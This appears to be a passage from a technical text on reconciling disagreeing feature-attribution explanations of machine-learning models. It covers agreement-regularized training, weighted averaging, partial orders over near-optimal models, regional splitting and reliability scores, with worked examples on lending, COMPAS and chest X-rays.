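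### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. While a neural network trains, they calculate the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients for each example and penalize the network when the two disagree. The loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, r\big]$$

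where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $s$ is Spearman's rho between the two sets of attributions, and $r$ is their ordinary linear correlation. A larger $\lambda$ gives agreement more weight relative to accuracy, and $\mu$, usually 0.75, divides that weight between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before the correlations, but training minimizes the loss, so a plus sign would reward disagreement. Training also needs gradients, which exact ranks don't provide, so the researchers use a smooth approximation of the ranks.

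They tested the method on three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On California housing data, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87% with ordinary training. Agreement also rose between methods that weren't in the loss, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which corresponds to a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.12 to 0.58. In an example on electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On all three datasets the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model, although that is an easy standard for a neural network to meet.

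Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the attributions agreed only because they had become meaningless. They added random features to the data and counted how often one of them ranked among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the penalty, compared with over 98% for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the penalty reduced the rate from 43.1% to less than 1%. The attributions had therefore not become completely meaningless, but a method can ignore useless features and still rank the useful ones in the wrong order.

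The networks also became more nearly linear as $\lambda$ increased. Linearity alone didn't produce agreement, however. When the researchers made networks more linear with an ordinary penalty on large weights, agreement hardly changed. Theory explains why, since even in a linear model the gradient ranks features by $\beta$ and Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, by $\beta x$. If two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the probability that both methods put the feature with the larger coefficient first is

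$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{|\beta_1|}{|\beta_2|}$$

With coefficients of 1.2 and 1, the probability is 56%, and with coefficients of 10 and 1, it is 94%. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty by relying heavily on a few features and very little on the rest. Comparing its permutation importances with those of an ordinarily trained network would show whether this happened.

Training a network so that attribution methods agree can make its explanations more accurate only in a limited sense. If the new network is simpler, a single ranking may describe it better, which helps anyone who deploys it. But we learn nothing from these explanations about the network that ordinary training would have produced. Agreement also loses much of its value as a check, because the network was trained to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test whether people make better decisions with such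 networks.

### Averaging explanations

Aggregation leaves the model alone and combines the conflicting rankings into one. The simplest version averages the ranks that each feature receives. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, weight the average by a confidence $c_i$ for each method, so that feature $j$ gets

$$\bar r_j = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, r_{ij}}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is its rank according to method $i$. A method's confidence is high if it agrees with the other methods. To measure this, they find the examples whose attributions are most similar to those of the case in question according to one method, and check whether these examples are also close to it according to another. This comparison uses all the features, so unlike top-k overlap it stays fairly stable when there are hundreds of them.

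The combined rankings were tested on eight datasets as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar known examples. The weighted average did at least as well as a plain average on seven of the eight datasets for local explanations, but brought no significant improvement for global ones.

The test can't show that the combined ranking is faithful. Good feature weights help a nearest-neighbour model predict the outcome, but the original network may not have used those features. The weighting also favours methods that resemble one another. For example, two related methods might agree perfectly while a third has an alignment of 0.2 with each. If each method's confidence is its average alignment with the other two, the related methods get 0.6 each and the third gets 0.2. The third method's share of the vote then falls from a third to a seventh, even if it is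 the only correct one.

Averages are also hard to interpret when the methods measure different things. A gradient rank reflects how the output responds to small changes in a feature, while a Shapley rank reflects the feature's contribution to the output, so their average measures neither. Averaging over models has a similar problem, as Bensmail's averaged gene lists showed.

### Keeping only what all good models agree on

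Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, prefer silence to a compromise. They fix one attribution method, consider every model whose loss is at most $\epsilon$, and report that feature $j$ matters at least as much as feature $i$ only if all those models agree:

$$|\phi_i(h,x)| \le |\phi_j(h,x)| \quad \text{for every good model } h$$

Here $\phi_i(h,x)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for input $x$. They also leave out any feature whose attribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered.

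Suppose a lender has three equally good models, which give these attributions for one applicant:

| | Income | Debt | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Model C | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The average ranks income above debt, but model B ranks debt first. All three models rank both income and debt above age, so the partial order keeps those two statements and leaves income and debt unordered. The average Kendall's tau between the models is only 0.56, although they disagree on just one pair of features. Adding a model can remove statements from the partial order but cannot add any. For example, if a fourth good model scored income at 3, debt at 5 and age at 4, only the statement that debt outranks age would remain.

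A partial order that ranks one feature above another only when all models agree can preserve a minority view that deserves attention. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, played symmetrical roles. For the chosen input, four networks ranked $x_2$ first, and so did the average. The fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked $x_1$ first. The partial order put both features above $x_3$ but did not rank either above the other, consistent with their symmetrical roles.

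For some kinds of model they can check every good model without training them one by one. In a linear model, the difference between two features' attributions is a weighted sum $a^\top w$ of the model's coefficients $w$. If $\hat w$ are the best coefficients and $\hat L$ is their squared loss, the smallest and largest values among all the good models are

$$a^\top \hat w \pm \sqrt{(\epsilon - \hat L)\; a^\top A^{-1} a}$$

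where $A$ is the matrix of average products of the features. If the range for the difference includes both signs, the two features stay unordered.

The formula also shows why correlated features are hard to rank. Take two standardized features with correlation $\rho$, both equal to 1 in the case being explained. For the difference between their attributions, $a^\top A^{-1} a$ is $2/(1-\rho)$. This is 2 if the features are uncorrelated and 40 if $\rho$ is 0.95, which makes the range of the difference about 4.5 times as wide. For the sum, it is $2/(1+\rho)$, or 1.03 when $\rho$ is 0.95. The features' combined attribution therefore varies little across good models, but the way it is split between them varies much more.

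Laberge and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their house-price example by keeping only one feature from each strongly correlated pair. They counted a model as good if its error was at most $200 above the best model's, on houses worth roughly $50,000 to $500,000. For one of the most expensive houses, the quality of its materials and finish ranked first in every good model, but the order of three other important features varied. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best model but raised it in some other good models, so the explanation left that feature out.

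In another example, they fitted models to COMPAS scores and compared two defendants whom ProPublica had contrasted in an investigation of the tool. A 22-year-old Black man with no earlier offences scored 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three scored 3. In the best-fitting model, both age and race helped to explain the higher score. Age was the most important factor in every model with a loss up to 2% higher, but race had the opposite sign in some of them. An auditor could report that age mattered most for this class of models, but could not report a finding about race. The models used seven features and COMPAS uses up to 137, so neither statement applies directly to COMPAS.

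The main limitation of the partial order is that it describes what good models have in common, while a decision usually comes from one model. If the lender deployed model B, debt was the leading factor in its score, regardless of models A and C. Partial orders are better suited to questions about the data, such as which properties of a house predict its price. They also depend on the tolerance, because a large $\epsilon$ admits so many models that few statements hold for all of them.

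A unanimous ranking can also be misleading. The approach requires complete and linear attribution methods, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies. Even if all good models rank income first, this does not show whether a higher income would raise the score. The calculations cover only additive models, kernel models and random forests. For neural networks, researchers would have to rely on a sample of trained copies, as in the example with five networks, and might miss good models that disagree.

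### Dividing the data into regions

GRANITE, the procedure that Herbinger and colleagues used to split the bicycle-rental data, looks for regions $\Omega_k$ that minimize the total difference between two explanations:

$$\sum_k E_{\Omega_k}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi_1(i)$ and $\phi_2(i)$ are the two scores of feature $i$ within a region, and $\ell$ may be the absolute or squared difference. Splitting can remove disagreement that comes from correlated features as well as disagreement about interactions.

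In the toy model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, two attribution methods can disagree over the full data but agree within a region of it. The feature $x_3$ is 1 or -1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normally distributed around $x_3$ with a standard deviation of 1. When $x_4 = 1$, a method that treats the features as independent gives $x_4$ a score of 2. A method that accounts for the correlation gives it 2.76, because a high $x_4$ makes it more likely that $x_3$ is 1. Within the region where $x_3 = 1$, $x_4$ carries no further information about $x_3$, so both methods give the same score, $2(x_4 - 1)$.

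That score is zero for $x_4 = 1$, so the methods now agree on a value that neither gave before. The explanation compares the case with others in its region, where $x_4$ averages 1, instead of with the whole dataset. The score of $x_3$ is also zero, because $x_3$ doesn't vary within the region. Its effect is now in the rule that defines the region. A report of the regional scores therefore needs to include that rule and the differences between regions, or an important feature may seem irrelevant.

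The regions also depend on which two explanations the researcher wants to reconcile. Even where those two agree, a third may not, and many small regions would be as hard to understand as the original conflict. Still, a good split identifies the feature that caused the disagreement.

### Flagging unstable cases

Thackshanaramana's Explanation Reliability Score is the average rho between different models' explanations of one case. It sorts cases by how much the choice of model matters, without reconciling the explanations. An institution would report explanations with confidence if they score above 0.7, disclose that they are tentative if they score between 0.5 and 0.7, and send cases below 0.5 to a person. The COMPAS defendant in the worked example scored 0.38 and would go to human review.

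To test the score, the study calculated it from four of its five models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and 34.1% of those with a score below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so performance on new data could be worse. The test was also fairly easy because three of the five models were similar kinds of boosted trees. Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees. Calculating the score requires several trained models, which an institution may have while choosing one but often won't have afterwards.

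If the score is high, another model of the kinds already included will probably get a similar explanation. That doesn't show the explanation is correct, since all the models might have been explained with the same misleading attribution method. A low score may not matter to someone who wants to know why the deployed model refused them.

### What an auditor or clinician can claim

Suppose a network predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and its Grad-CAM map is brightest over the lower left lung. From this map alone, a clinician can say that Grad-CAM, at the chosen layer, attributes the most support for the pneumonia score to that area. The map doesn't establish that the area is diseased, or that the prediction would have been different without it. To test the latter, someone could replace the area with healthy tissue from comparable X-rays and run the network again. If the predicted probability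 of pneumonia drops from 0.90 to 0.30, and replacing other areas of the same size barely changes it, the clinician can say that the prediction depended on that area.

An auditor can use a single heatmap to decide what to test. If it highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, the auditor can cover the marker on many X-rays to see how much the network relies on it. The auditor should run this test even if the heatmap doesn't highlight the marker, because the network may still rely on it.

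Agreement between maps justifies a stronger claim only if the maps could easily have disagreed. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input may match because their formulas are similar. Agreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion is more convincing if it is well above their agreement on mismatched X-rays and on a network with random weights. The clinician can then say that two different methods point to the same area for this network. If maps from separately trained networks also highlight that area, the auditor can say that the result doesn't depend on one training run, although all the networks may have learned the same hospital marker.

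When attribution maps of the same prediction conflict, keeping only the most plausible one would misrepresent the evidence. The auditor should first use Sarpong and Commey's checking protocol to rule out mismatched settings and sampling error. If the conflict remains, the auditor can report what each method measures and which areas all the methods rank highly, but can't name a single most important area unless a direct test, such as replacing each disputed area in turn, identifies it.

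Conflicting maps aren't by themselves a reason to doubt the diagnosis. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's experiments, networks predicted hardly any better on pictures for which their maps agreed. But if one network predicts pneumonia and another predicts a healthy lung, at least one of them is wrong, and the clinician has good reason to ask for a second opinion.
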